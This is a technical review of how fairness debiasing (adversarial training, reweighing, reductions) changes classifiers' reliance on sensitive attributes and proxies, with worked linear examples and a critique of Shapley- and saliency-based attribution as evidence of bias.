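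Without a constraint, the rule accepts everyone whose probability is at least one half. Narrowing the gap requires accepting more people from the disadvantaged group or fewer from the advantaged group. Each change reduces accuracy, and the reduction is smallest for people whose probability is closest to one half. Changing the decisions for those people first amounts to moving each group's cut-off.

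A second theorem compares this group-specific rule with group-blind classifiers, which use the attribute only in training, as in the hair-length example. A group-blind classifier that accepts the same share of each group is never more accurate than the group-specific rule, and is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions. This is because the group-specific rule accepts the people with the highest probabilities in each group, so any other rule with the same shares must replace some of them with people who have lower probabilities.

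Hardt and colleagues have a related result for every oblivious criterion, including equalised odds. An optimal predictor under any such criterion can take just two inputs, the best unconstrained score and the sensitive attribute, because the score already contains all the information the predictor needs from the other features.

These theorems assume that the true probabilities are known, which is never quite true in practice, and they measure accuracy against the recorded labels. They also do not imply that reliance on A must grow. Suppose X has the same distribution in both groups and the unconstrained score is X − 3A. Parity then requires cut-offs on this score that are three points apart, which is equivalent to a single cut-off on X, so the group-specific cut-offs undo the model's use of A.

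### Withholding the attribute

If the predictor cannot use A, it can compensate with a proxy. Add a feature Z to the worked example, equal to 2A plus its own standard normal noise. Z has no effect on Y, so an unconstrained predictor would give it no weight. With A withheld, parity requires a linear score aX + cZ to satisfy a + 2c = 0, because the group gaps in X and Z are 1 and 2. The part of the error that depends on a is then (1 − a)² + a²/4, which is smallest at a = 0.8. The best linear predictor is

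score = 0.8X − 0.4Z + 0.5

This predictor satisfies parity and does not rely on A in the sense defined earlier. But it penalises people for a feature irrelevant to the outcome, and the penalty varies within each group. Someone with X = 1.3 and Z = 2 scores lower than someone in the same group with X = 1 and Z = 1, even though the first person's expected outcome is higher. Lipton and colleagues' hair-length example has the same structure. As the proxy becomes more precise, the weight on X approaches 1 and the proxy term approaches −A, so the model comes closer to using the attribute itself.

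Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove a general version of this result for two groups. When the sensitive attribute A is not an input, the best predictor under demographic parity depends on only two quantities: the expected outcome given a person's features, and a measure of how strongly those features indicate one group over the other. The predictor therefore relies on an estimate of A. They also prove that this predictor does not, in general, preserve the order of expected outcomes within a group, whereas the best predictor that takes A as an input does.

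*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) finds that the optimal decision cut-off depends on each person's estimated probability of group membership. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this kind of adjustment to several sensitive attributes at once.

The best rule can be strange when there is no separate proxy. Suppose a decision-maker sees only X in the worked example, must accept half of each group, and wants the people it accepts to have the highest possible average Y. The best rule accepts people with X above 1.73 or between −0.73 and 0.5, but rejects those between 0.5 and 1.73. It has to use X as evidence about both the outcome and the group. The people it accepts have an average Y of only 0.59, compared with 1.30 under group-specific cut-offs and 1.40 under a single cut-off with no parity requirement. Accepting people at random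 would give 0.50.

An example from insurance shows why someone might object to using a proxy for the attribute to compensate for group differences. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) consider a model in which a customer's expected claims equal a feature X₁. A second feature, X₂, affects how variable the claims are but not their average. A protected characteristic has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂, and does not help to predict claims once both features are known. Lindholm and colleagues regard X₁ as a non-discriminatory price, yet it violates both demographic parity and equalised odds.

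They write that parity would force this insurer to charge everyone the same price. That is true if the price can depend only on X₁, but the insurer could instead base it on 0.99X₁ − 0.11X₂. This combination is uncorrelated with the protected characteristic, and therefore independent of it, because all the variables are jointly normal. It predicts claims nearly as well as X₁, but it gives customers a discount for a high X₂ even though X₂ has nothing to do with their expected claims.

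### Equalised odds needs a smaller correction

Equalised odds compares only people with the same outcome, which leaves a smaller gap to cancel. In the worked example, suppose two people have the same Y but different A. The person with A = 0 starts one point lower, so their noise must total one point more to reach the same Y. On average, half of that extra noise is in e and half is in n. The half in e raises X, which reduces the gap in X from one point to half a point. To cancel the remaining gap, the weight on A must be minus half the weight on X.

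The best linear predictor of this kind is 1.06X − 0.53A + 0.24. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) gives a general condition on the covariances of the score, the outcome and the attribute, which leads to the same ratio between the coefficients of A and X. The table compares this predictor with the others.

| Requirement | Best linear predictor | Mean squared error | Gap in average scores | Change in score if A goes from 0 to 1 |
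|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Equalised odds | 1.06X − 0.53A + 0.24 | 1.06 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| Parity | X − A + 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Parity, A withheld, proxy Z available | 0.8X − 0.4Z + 0.5 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity, A and Z withheld | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |

The size of the correction depends on how predictable the outcome is. If n has variance s² instead of 1, the gap in X among people with the same Y is s²/(1 + s²). The gap shrinks to zero as the noise disappears, as it should, since a perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds. If the outcome is very noisy, the gap approaches one point and equalised odds requires almost the same correction as parity.

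This solution depends on the noise being normal. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) shows that in a similar linear model with non-normal noise, no linear predictor that uses X can satisfy equalised odds exactly. The correction may still go in a similar direction, but a trained model would have to approximate equalised odds or use a non-linear rule.

### When the effect should not appear

Debiasing should remove reliance on A when the other features are independent of it. Those features then have no group difference for the model to offset, so any gap in its outputs comes from its direct use of A. Tierny and colleagues restate an earlier result for this case, in which the best parity predictor replaces the group-specific intercepts with their average. It is not enough for the features to have the same average in each group, as the example with unequal spreads showed.

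Compensation is also difficult if the predictor has neither the attribute nor a good proxy. Training may then conceal the group by making the predictor's output less informative. *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification* (2019) describes an experiment in which the predictor had an extra input containing noise. As the correlation between the label and the sensitive attribute increased, adversarial training gave the noise more weight relative to the other inputs.

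When the attribute is available and the other features differ between groups, the outcome depends on which source of the gap is larger. Tierny and colleagues' experiments suggest that both cases occur in real data. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between the groups' cumulative score distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the methods they compared averages out the intercepts but leaves the other weights unchanged, which removes b and keeps wd.

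That method reduced unfairness from 0.43 to 0.08 when predicting law students' grades, with race as the sensitive attribute. Most of the gap therefore came from the direct use of race, so enforcing full parity should make the model rely on race less. On data about violent crime in US communities, grouped by the share of Black residents, the same method reduced unfairness only from 0.61 to 0.54. Most of that gap came from other features, so enforcing full parity should make the model rely on the sensitive attribute more.

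## What attribution studies find before and after debiasing

In theory, enforcing parity increases reliance on the sensitive attribute when the other features contribute more to the gap between groups than the attribute itself does. Researchers can check whether adversarial training does this in real networks by attributing a model's outputs to its features before and after debiasing. Begley and colleagues ran the closest test of this kind, using an attribution method they designed for questions about fairness.

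### Attributing the gap between groups

An ordinary Shapley value is a feature's share of the model's output for one person. A fairness Shapley value is a feature's share of the gap in average scores between two groups. To calculate it, Begley and colleagues replace the score f(x) with a signed and rescaled version:

g(x) = f(x) / P(A = 0) for a person with A = 0

g(x) = −f(x) / P(A = 1) for a person with A = 1

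Averaging g over the whole population gives the average score of one group minus the average score of the other, because dividing by each group's share of the population cancels out its size. Begley and colleagues compute each feature's Shapley value for g and average the results over everyone. The averages, Φᵢ, obey a sum rule:

Σ Φᵢ = E[f(x) | A = 0] − E[f(x) | A = 1]

The right-hand side is the demographic parity gap of a classifier that predicts "yes" with probability f(x). A classifier with a fixed threshold may have a somewhat different gap.

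The Shapley calculation repeatedly replaces a person's feature values, including sex, with other people's. The person's true group always determines the sign of g, so the calculation credits the sex feature only for its effect on the score.

For a linear model, a feature's fairness Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its group averages:

Φᵢ = βᵢ (E[xᵢ | A = 0] − E[xᵢ | A = 1])

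In the working-hours example, where A is 0 for men and 1 for women, this gives the following contributions. Positive numbers favour men.

| Score | Contribution of hours | Contribution of sex | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| H − 2A | +8 | +2 | 10 |
| H + 8A | +8 | −8 | 0 |

An attribution method that reports only the size of each contribution would show that sex's contribution increased fourfold, but not that it now offsets the effect of hours.

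The same approach works for equalised odds if the calculation compares only people with the same true label.

*Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (Little, Navarro and colleagues, 2026) proposes two simpler ways to attribute a gap. One shuffles a feature's values among people and measures how the model's fairness changes. The other compares models trained with and without the feature. In the model H − 2A, shuffling the sex column would reduce the gap from 10 points to 8, so sex would count as a source of unfairness. In H + 8A, the same shuffle would increase the gap from zero to 8, so sex would count as a source of fairness. But shuffling the hours column in H + 8A would also open an eight-point gap, this time in women's favour. If the score ignores which group is ahead, hours and sex both appear to make the model fairer. Fairness Shapley values, unlike such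 a score, show that the two features move the gap in opposite directions.

### Training a correction to an existing model

Begley and colleagues also changed how debiasing works so that they could examine the change separately. They first train an ordinary network f and freeze its weights. They then train a second network whose output, δ(x), adjusts the first network's score:

corrected score = σ(σ⁻¹(f(x)) + δ(x))

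Here σ⁻¹ converts a probability to log-odds and σ converts log-odds back to a probability, which keeps the corrected score between 0 and 1. For example, an original score of 0.30 and a δ of 0.5 give a corrected score of about 0.41. The adversary receives the corrected score, and adversarial training changes only the second network.

Shapley values are additive across models, so each feature's contribution to the corrected model is the sum of its contributions to the original model and to the correction (the corrected score minus the original). Attribution can therefore show which features the original model used to produce a gap and which ones the correction used to close it.

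The user chooses which inputs the correction receives. These can be all the features, or only the original score and the sensitive attribute, in which case the correction adjusts scores by group. The user can also leave out the attribute.

### The result on Adult

Begley and colleagues ran their main test on the Adult income data, with sex as the sensitive attribute and demographic parity as the fairness criterion. After they removed incomplete records, the data covered 45,222 people and 12 features. The original network and the correction each had one hidden layer of 50 units.

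In the original network, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature and was also a major source of the gap between men and women. The correction used sex, marital status and relationship to reduce the gap, and these features lost some of their predictive power. In the corrected network, marital status and most other features still favoured men, while sex and relationship favoured women by almost the same total amount.

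The contribution of sex very probably changed sign. It favours women in the corrected network but seems to have favoured men in the original. When Begley and colleagues retrained the original network to ignore sex, the gap fell slightly, even though marital status and relationship contributed more to it than before. Unless some other feature's contribution fell, the retraining must have removed a contribution from sex that favoured men.

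It is less clear that reliance on sex grew. Begley and colleagues describe how the contributions balance, but they don't compare the size of the contribution from sex before and after debiasing. A change from +0.05 to −0.05, for instance, would reverse the model's use of sex without increasing it. In the 2018 synthetic example of Zhang and colleagues, the weight on the sensitive attribute changed sign but became slightly smaller. The Adult experiment is therefore good evidence that adversarial training produces compensating use of the attribute in a real task, but weaker evidence that it increases reliance.

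The corrected network used relationship, a proxy for sex, to compensate even though sex itself was available. One likely reason is that relationship lets a network lower the scores of husbands and raise those of wives while still treating marriage as a sign of a high income. An adjustment for sex alone would apply equally to married and unmarried people.

This result comes from one correction to one network on one dataset. Freezing the original network may also have encouraged compensation, because that network keeps using marital status unless the correction learns to undo it. But the theory also predicts compensation in networks trained from scratch. With the gap below half a percentage point, the best corrected network classified 83.0% of people correctly, and the best network trained from scratch classified 83.2% correctly. Predicting a low income for everyone would give an accuracy of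 only roughly 75%, so neither network reached parity by discarding most of its information.

### Counting the decisions that change

A more direct test of reliance is to change the sensitive attribute and count how many decisions change. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019) reports such a test on Adult. The researchers made four copies of each person, one for each combination of two genders and two races, and checked whether a network gave all four the same prediction. They also made two copies that differed only in whether the person was a husband or a wife.

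"Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness" compares an ordinary network with three alternatives: the adversarial debiasing of Zhang and colleagues, a projection method that removes gender, race and a learned direction that predicts gender from the inputs, and the paper's own method, SenSR. SenSR trains a network to perform well even when the sensitive features or closely related ones change. The results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

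| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Projection | SenSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every gender and race | 86.5% | 84.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Same prediction as husband and as wife | 84.8% | 80.7% | 86.8% | 93.4% |
| Gender gap in correct predictions | 17.9 points | 8.2 points | 14.5 points | 6.8 points |
| Race gap in correct predictions | 8.9 points | 7.0 points | 6.4 points | 5.5 points |
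| Balanced accuracy | 82.9% | 81.5% | 82.7% | 78.9% |

Adversarial debiasing more than halved the gender gap, which combines the differences between men and women in how often the network correctly identifies high earners and low earners. But the share of people whose prediction depended on their recorded gender or race rose from 13.5% to 15.9%, and the share whose prediction depended on being a husband or a wife rose from 15.2% to 19.3%.

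This is the clearest numerical evidence that reliance can grow, although the increases are small. The standard errors are as large as one percentage point, so chance could plausibly explain the 2.4-point rise for gender and race. The 4.1-point rise for husbands and wives is harder to attribute to chance. The test changes gender and race together, so it does not isolate the effect of either. It also counts only predictions that cross the threshold, so the count could rise because more scores are close to the threshold, even if the attribute moves each score as much as before.

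Projection had nearly the opposite effect. It eliminated reliance on gender and race, but most of the gender gap remained because other features still produced it. SenSR reduced both the gap and the reliance, but balanced accuracy fell by four points. This fits the theory that a model can narrow a gap without using the attribute if it discards some of the information in the other features.

*Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (2021) includes the same comparison but takes its figures for adversarial debiasing from the earlier study, so it does not confirm them independently. Its own method, which trains ensembles of decision trees, was about as accurate as adversarial debiasing and gave much more consistent predictions when the sensitive features changed.

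Another test for proxies identifies what a rejected person would have to change to be accepted. If the changes make a person from a disadvantaged group look more like a member of the advantaged group, the model is probably still using proxies. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) applies this test to several debiased models, including an adversarial one. The debiased models did best on datasets where the other features revealed the sensitive attribute accurately, such as Adult, but rarely where the features revealed little about it. Overall, they did not improve fairness consistently. The test measures something broader than reliance on the attribute, but the results also suggest that the effect of debiasing on a model's use of group information varies between datasets.

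In *Enhancing Fairness and Explainability in Student Performance Prediction Using Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Hou and Chen (2026) applied an adversarial method to data from two Portuguese schools, treating gender, socioeconomic status and parental education as sensitive. They report that the demographic parity gap fell from 15.3% to 4.2%. In their abstract, they also list parental education among the features with the most influence on predictions, but do not specify whether that ranking comes from a debiased model. Parental education may have remained influential after debiasing, but it is unclear whether its influence rose or fell.

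### Debiasing without an adversary

In theory, compensating use depends on the fairness criterion and the data, so other debiasing methods should produce it too. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, tested this with logistic regression and three interventions. Reweighing changes how much each training case counts. The reductions approach looks for the most accurate classifier that meets a fairness constraint. Calibrated equalised odds adjusts a trained model's predictions.

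One of their simulations closely resembles the earlier proxy example. The label depends only on a feature X₂, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the sensitive attribute. Another feature, X₁, has no effect on the label, and the researchers gradually increased its correlation with the attribute from 0 to 1. An accurate model would use X₂ and ignore both X₁ and the attribute.

Reweighing and calibrated equalised odds produced models that used the attribute to counteract the group difference in X₂. The reductions approach used X₁ to compensate instead. As X₁ became a better proxy for the attribute, its models used X₁ more, even though it was irrelevant to the label. This let them use more of the information in X₂ and become more accurate while still meeting the fairness constraint. The linear predictor 0.8X − 0.4Z + 0.5 used its irrelevant proxy Z in the same way.

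Grabowicz and colleagues call the use of the attribute in this simulation "reverse discrimination", because the original labels did not depend on the attribute and the group difference in X₂ might be legitimate. Someone who thinks past injustice caused that difference could accept the same mathematics and call the use of the attribute a correction.

The researchers found similar changes in real data. On COMPAS, Adult and a German credit dataset, most of the methods either used the sensitive attribute or altered the influence of at least one of the two features most closely correlated with it. In Adult, those features were being a husband and having a spouse in the armed forces. To make the racial bias in COMPAS stronger, the researchers altered the data by removing 500 Black defendants who had not reoffended.

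Debiasing can also reduce an attribute's influence. *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability* (2019) reports that after reweighing on the Adult dataset, race fell in the SHAP ranking of features while age rose from sixth to fourth. Race's fall is consistent with the theory if most of the original gap came from the direct use of race.

*Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* (2022) reports another decline, this time in feature interactions. Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In a model trained on law-school data, gender interacted relatively strongly with age, and race with full-time status. These interactions largely disappeared after bias mitigation, while interactions between other features became stronger. But weaker interactions do not necessarily mean less reliance. The score H + 8A relies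 on sex even though sex and hours do not interact, because being a woman adds eight points regardless of hours.

### Changes in feature rankings

In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) studied a wider range of models to see whether fairness constraints change the explanations that doctors might use to decide whether to trust a model. One dataset concerns urinary tract infections in young children with a fever, another concerns serious bleeding in patients taking blood thinners, and the third is COMPAS. In each, they compared Black people with everyone else.

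They used exponentiated gradient reduction, a version of the reductions approach, rather than an adversary, with equalised odds as the constraint. It worked well on the fairness measure. On COMPAS, for example, the largest difference in error rates fell from 0.31–0.40, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07.

Anderson and Visweswaran ranked each model's features by their average absolute SHAP value, then calculated the rank correlation between the rankings before and after debiasing. A correlation of 1 means the order did not change, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

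| Model | Infection (7 features) | COMPAS (9 features) | Bleeding (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees. The rankings in the logistic regressions hardly changed. With seven features, swapping two neighbouring features gives a correlation of 0.96. A correlation of 0.61 means a much larger change, such as the top feature dropping to fifth place and the bottom two swapping.

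The low figure for the infection network calls for caution because debiasing cut the share of infections it detected from 53% to about 1%. A model that almost always predicts "no infection" can easily have equal error rates across groups, and its feature ranking means little. Debiasing also reduced the COMPAS network's accuracy from 74% to 65%. On the bleeding data, where the neural network remained accurate and the original gaps were small, its feature ranking was fairly stable.

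Anderson and Visweswaran describe some of the changes in ranking as statistically significant, but their test does not support this. They test whether the data rule out a correlation of zero, and when the data do not, they conclude that the rankings differ. With few features, the data often cannot rule out zero. By this standard, the random forest's ranking changed significantly on the infection data, where the correlation was 0.93, but the neural network's ranking for non-Black patients in the bleeding data did not, even though the correlation was only 0.76.

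These results show that fairness constraints can change which features matter most to a model, but a single correlation across all features does not show whether race became more or less important. Rankings by absolute SHAP value also miss changes of sign. A parity constraint can turn the score X + A into X − A, which reverses the use of the attribute, but the rank correlation between the two models would be 1.

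Ma, Fabian and Lessmann, in *Examining the Impact of Bias Mitigation on Credit Scoring*, describe the effect of bias mitigation on explainability as unclear. They compared several methods on credit data and found that some improved fairness but made explanations worse, while others did the reverse.

### Image classifiers

The strongest evidence that adversarial debiasing can reduce a model's use of a sensitive attribute comes from experiments on photographs. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, trained networks on the CelebA dataset to predict whether a person is smiling. They treated wearing a necktie as the protected attribute, and repeated the experiment with hats. Wearing a necktie is a proxy for being male, but they chose it partly because a necktie fits inside a small rectangle.

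They took ResNet-50, an image network already trained on general images, and trained it further on the smiling task. They set the correlation between neckties and smiling at various levels up to 0.8 by leaving out some of the photographs. They then debiased the network using separate photographs with the same correlation, and tested it on a balanced set without that correlation.

To see which parts of a photograph mattered, they used saliency maps, which give each pixel a score for its contribution to the prediction. They produced the maps with two standard techniques, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients. Four measures summarised the necktie area:

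- its share of the total relevance in the image
- the average fall in relevance per pixel after debiasing
- the share of its pixels where relevance fell
- whether the fall was statistically significant across images

The original network clearly used the necktie area, apparently as evidence that a person was not smiling. Among people wearing neckties, the area supported the correct answer when they were not smiling and counted against the correct answer when they were.

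Sztukiewicz and colleagues compared three types of debiasing. Adjusting the decision threshold narrowed the gap in error rates but left the saliency maps unchanged, because it doesn't alter the network. Adversarial training with Zhang and colleagues' method achieved the best equalised odds of any method and also reduced the relevance of the necktie area. The third type, concept removal, finds and suppresses the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a necktie. It had the largest effect on the maps and improved equalised odds, although it does not aim at any fairness criterion. The results for hats led to the same conclusions.

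Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that fairer models tend to pay less attention to the protected attribute, and vice versa. The threshold method is an exception because it improved fairness without changing attention. The evidence for the adversarial method is mixed. It scored well on the summary measures, but its averaged maps showed only modest reductions in the necktie area and otherwise looked much like the original network's.

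Compensating use could also register as reduced use in these measures. The average fall is the old relevance minus the new, without absolute values, so a necktie area that went from supporting a prediction to counting equally strongly against it would register as a large fall. The maps do not suggest that this happened here, but the measure alone would not rule it out.

### Why tables and images may give different results

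In the Adult dataset, sex is a column, so a network can compensate by changing the weight on that input without changing how it uses education or working hours. An image network receives only pixels, so it cannot rely on the sensitive attribute directly. The saliency study measured the use of a proxy, the pixels around the neck.

An image network could still compensate if it learned to infer the attribute from those pixels, but this is harder than reading it from a column. Compensation might also be harder to detect. Sex affects a person's hair, jaw, skin and clothes, so an adjustment for sex could draw on the whole photograph, including the mouth, which the network also needs to recognise a smile. A relevance map that highlights the mouth would not show whether the network used it to recognise a smile or to adjust for sex.

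The type of input may matter less than the fairness criterion and the source of the gap. Begley and colleagues enforced demographic parity on data in which marital status and other features carried much of the difference between men and women, and the theory predicts compensation under those conditions. In the saliency study, the adversarial method aimed at equalised odds. Smiling people presumably have much the same mouths whether or not they wear neckties, so among people with the same label, the rest of the image contains little group difference to offset. Most of the gap then comes from the network's direct use of the necktie, and the simplest way to close it is for the network to stop using the necktie.

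If this explanation is right, an adversary that enforced demographic parity on the same photographs should instead teach the network to count a necktie as evidence of a smile. The way the original network used the necktie suggests that people wearing one smiled less often in the training data, so even a network that looked only at mouths would predict fewer smiles for them. To equalise the rates without losing much accuracy, the network would have to use the necktie to offset that difference.

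## What attribution scores can and cannot show

The attribution studies treat a feature's score as evidence about bias. A suitable score can show how a model uses sex, but the gap between groups depends on all the features together. A model has therefore not necessarily become more biased if its score for sex rises after debiasing, and it may still be biased if the score falls to zero. The score also depends on the analyst's choices.

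### Lowering a score without removing the gap

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, deliberately lowered the apparent importance of a sensitive feature. They took trained neural networks and trained them further with an extra term in the loss:

new loss = L + (α/n) Σ |∂L/∂xⱼ|

Here L is the ordinary prediction loss, xⱼ is the sensitive feature and the sum runs over the n training cases. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in the feature changes the loss, so the extra term penalizes sensitivity to the feature. The weight α was 3.

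They then ranked the features for each person with six attribution methods, including SHAP. On the Adult data, gender's average rank under SHAP fell from 4.5 to 12.0, where 13 is the least important. Its rank fell similarly under the other five methods, even though the penalty did not target any of them specifically. The penalty also worked on COMPAS and on two datasets about bank customers.

The predictions changed more than the paper's phrase "little change in accuracy" suggests. On the Adult test data, about 10% of predictions changed and accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. On COMPAS, more than 18% changed. But some gaps between groups grew, some shrank and some stayed about the same. You could therefore tell little from gender's low rank about whether the network treated men and women equally.

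It is less clear whether the networks stopped using the sensitive feature. The data record gender as one of two numbers, and a network can be insensitive to tiny changes around each number while still giving different outputs for the two. Dimanov and colleagues believe that their networks still used the feature, because those networks were more accurate than ones trained with the feature held constant. This evidence is weak for the Adult dataset, because Begley and colleagues removed a network's reliance on sex there without reducing its test accuracy.

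Begley and colleagues replaced the derivative with the difference between f(x, 1) and f(x, 0), so their penalty acted directly on reliance. As described earlier, the network stopped using sex, and the fairness Shapley value of sex fell to zero. But the network relied on marital status and relationship instead, so almost all of its predictions stayed the same and almost all of the gap remained.

The score of zero was correct, since the network no longer used sex, but the score did not measure the gap. An auditor who looked at that number alone would wrongly report that the problem had disappeared.

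Fairness Shapley values offer some protection against this mistake because they add up to the gap in average scores. If one feature's share is reduced and the gap is not, the other shares must increase. Begley and colleagues conclude that nobody can hide unfairness by manipulating the explanations of individual features. This holds for the total, which depends only on the model's scores for real people. But the total could be zero because the model has no group differences to offset or because large contributions cancel, so the individual shares still matter.

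### Two scores that disagree about the same model

Whether the attribute's score rises or falls after debiasing can depend on how SHAP handles correlated features. Interventional Shapley values fill in a person's missing features independently of the known ones, while conditional Shapley values fill them in as they occur among people who share the known ones. The two agree if all the features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that they can otherwise differ greatly, so a Shapley value means little unless the analyst states which kind it is.

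The earlier example, in which X equals A plus noise, shows how they can disagree. The unconstrained score was X, and the best score under demographic parity was X − A + 0.5. With two features, the Shapley value of A is the average of the change in the expected score when A is learned first and the change when A is learned after X.

For the unconstrained score, A has an interventional value of zero because the model does not use it. Its conditional value is the average of what A adds before and after X is known. Before X is known, learning that A = 1 raises the expected score by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1, because people in that group have a higher X on average. Once X is known, A adds nothing. The conditional value is therefore +0.25 for people with A = 1 and −0.25 for everyone else.

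For the debiased score, the interventional value of A is −0.5 for people with A = 1 and +0.5 for everyone else. Under the conditional definition, learning A before X doesn't change the expected score, because both groups have the same average score. Learning A after X changes the expected score only partly, because X is already evidence of the person's group. The conditional values average about −0.20 for people with A = 1 and +0.20 for everyone else.

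| | Unconstrained: X | Debiased: X − A + 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in average scores | 1 | 0 |
| Change in score if A goes from 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average absolute value of A, interventional | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average absolute value of A, conditional | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average signed value of A over everyone, either kind | 0 | 0 |
| A's share of the gap, interventional | 0 | −1 |
| A's share of the gap, conditional | +0.50 | −0.40 |

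A's importance rises sharply when measured with interventional values and falls slightly when measured with conditional values. Both calculations are correct, but neither average shows that the gap closed or that the model now uses A to offset X.

The table also shows why the type of average matters. The average absolute value, which Anderson and Visweswaran used for their rankings, does not show changes of sign. Averaging the signed values over everyone is worse, because the positive and negative values cancel and A appears to do nothing in either model. To see the compensation, the analyst has to average the signed values within each group and take the difference.

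### Which kind of Shapley value to use

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. They call interventional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and replaced each applicant's most important features with averages. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used interventional values to decide which features to replace first. In another experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. Conditional values identified more of these genes than interventional values did, because they spread credit among correlated genes even if the model uses only one of them.

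Reliance is a property of the model, so interventional values are the better choice for measuring it. But conditional values may help in finding proxies. Chen and colleagues note that these values can give a score to a sensitive attribute that is not an input, if the model uses features correlated with it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects this property to redlining, in which lenders use a person's neighbourhood as a proxy for race. By contrast, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) treats a score for an unused feature as misleading. The worked example supports both views, because the conditional value of 0.25 correctly signals that the unconstrained score differs between groups but would mislead anyone who took it as evidence that the model uses A.

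Interventional values have their own weakness because they require predictions for unrealistic people. On Adult, the calculation combines "female" with "husband", which almost never appear together in the training data. A network's output for such a person may be a poor guide to how it treats real applicants. The direct test of reliance has the same problem, because changing only a married man's recorded sex also creates a female husband.

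### The background sample

Interventional SHAP fills in the missing features with values from a sample of people called the background. In the debiased model above, a person with A = 1 gets a value of −0.5 for A if the background contains equal numbers from each group, −1 if everyone in it has A = 0, and zero if everyone has A = 1. The difference between the groups' average values for A is −1 in all three cases, so in a linear model A's share of the gap does not depend on the background.

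Ordinary choices of background may matter less than these extremes. *RelShap* (2026) argues that choosing between the training data and the full dataset makes a negligible difference when their distributions are similar. But SHAP is slow, so analysts often use a small random sample as the background, which adds noise. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recomputed explanations with several random backgrounds of 100 people. For one neural network on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the most important feature differed in 43% of comparisons between two runs for the same person. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs.

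These figures concern explanations of single predictions, so they do not show how much an average over a whole dataset would vary. They are still a reason why an analyst should use the same background sample before and after debiasing, since some of the apparent change could otherwise come from using a different sample.

### How the data represent a feature

The way an analyst encodes a feature can also change its score. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts income from eight features in recent census data. For one person, SHAP ranked age as the most important feature when it received the exact age. When the researchers grouped ages into 12 equal bands and represented each band by its median, age dropped to fifth, although the model and the explanation method were the same.

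Their explanation is that banding can make an unusual value look typical. If few people in a dataset are as young as 30, an exact age of 30 stands out. If everyone under 50 is put in one band, the same person looks like most other people, so SHAP attributes less of the prediction to age.

Merging racial categories also reduced the importance of race, sometimes sharply. On a public health insurance dataset, putting White and Black people in one category brought it close to zero. The researchers also used an optimisation algorithm to find age bands that made age look as unimportant as possible. The resulting explanations still matched the original predictions for at least 88% of people. In these tests, the model still used the original features, so its treatment of older people or racial groups had not changed.

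One-hot encoding, a common way to represent categories, splits a feature into several yes-or-no columns, such as "husband" and "wife" for relationship. An analyst who looks at only one column may miss much of the feature's effect. Hwang, Bell and colleagues therefore add up the attribution scores of all the columns that encode race.

### Retraining the model

Attribution scores from a single trained model may be unreliable even when every analytical choice is fixed. If two features carry nearly the same information, a model can put more weight on either one and predict equally well. Which one gets more weight may depend on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

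Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove, with a computer check of the proofs, that no ranking of correlated features can always reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order all at once. They apply this result to audits for proxy discrimination. If a proxy and a legitimate feature are strongly correlated and have similar true importance, an audit of one model will rank the proxy higher about half the time, so audits of two models trained on the same data can reach opposite conclusions.

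This problem affects features of similar importance. In one simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.9. When their true effects were equal, retraining reversed their order about half the time. When the effects were 1.1 and 0.9, the order was the same in all 20 models. But features of similar importance appear to be common, since 68% of the 77 public datasets in the paper's survey had unstable rankings.

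The proposed remedy is to train several models and average their attribution scores. Caraker and colleagues report that averaging over at least 25 models reduces reversals to below 1%. Features of equal importance then appear tied, so the average no longer ranks every pair.

This result matters for studies of debiasing because the marital status and relationship columns in the Adult dataset overlap heavily. One network might offset the gap mainly through relationship and another mainly through sex. Averaging absolute scores over such networks would show that both features matter, but could hide that a feature favours women in some networks and men in others. Signed averages, reported with their spread across seeds, would show this.

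### Deliberate manipulation

The choices above can mislead an honest analyst, and a model's owner can also exploit them. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) surveys many ways to do this, including altering the data, the model or the inputs. Dimanov and colleagues' networks and the optimised age bands are two examples.

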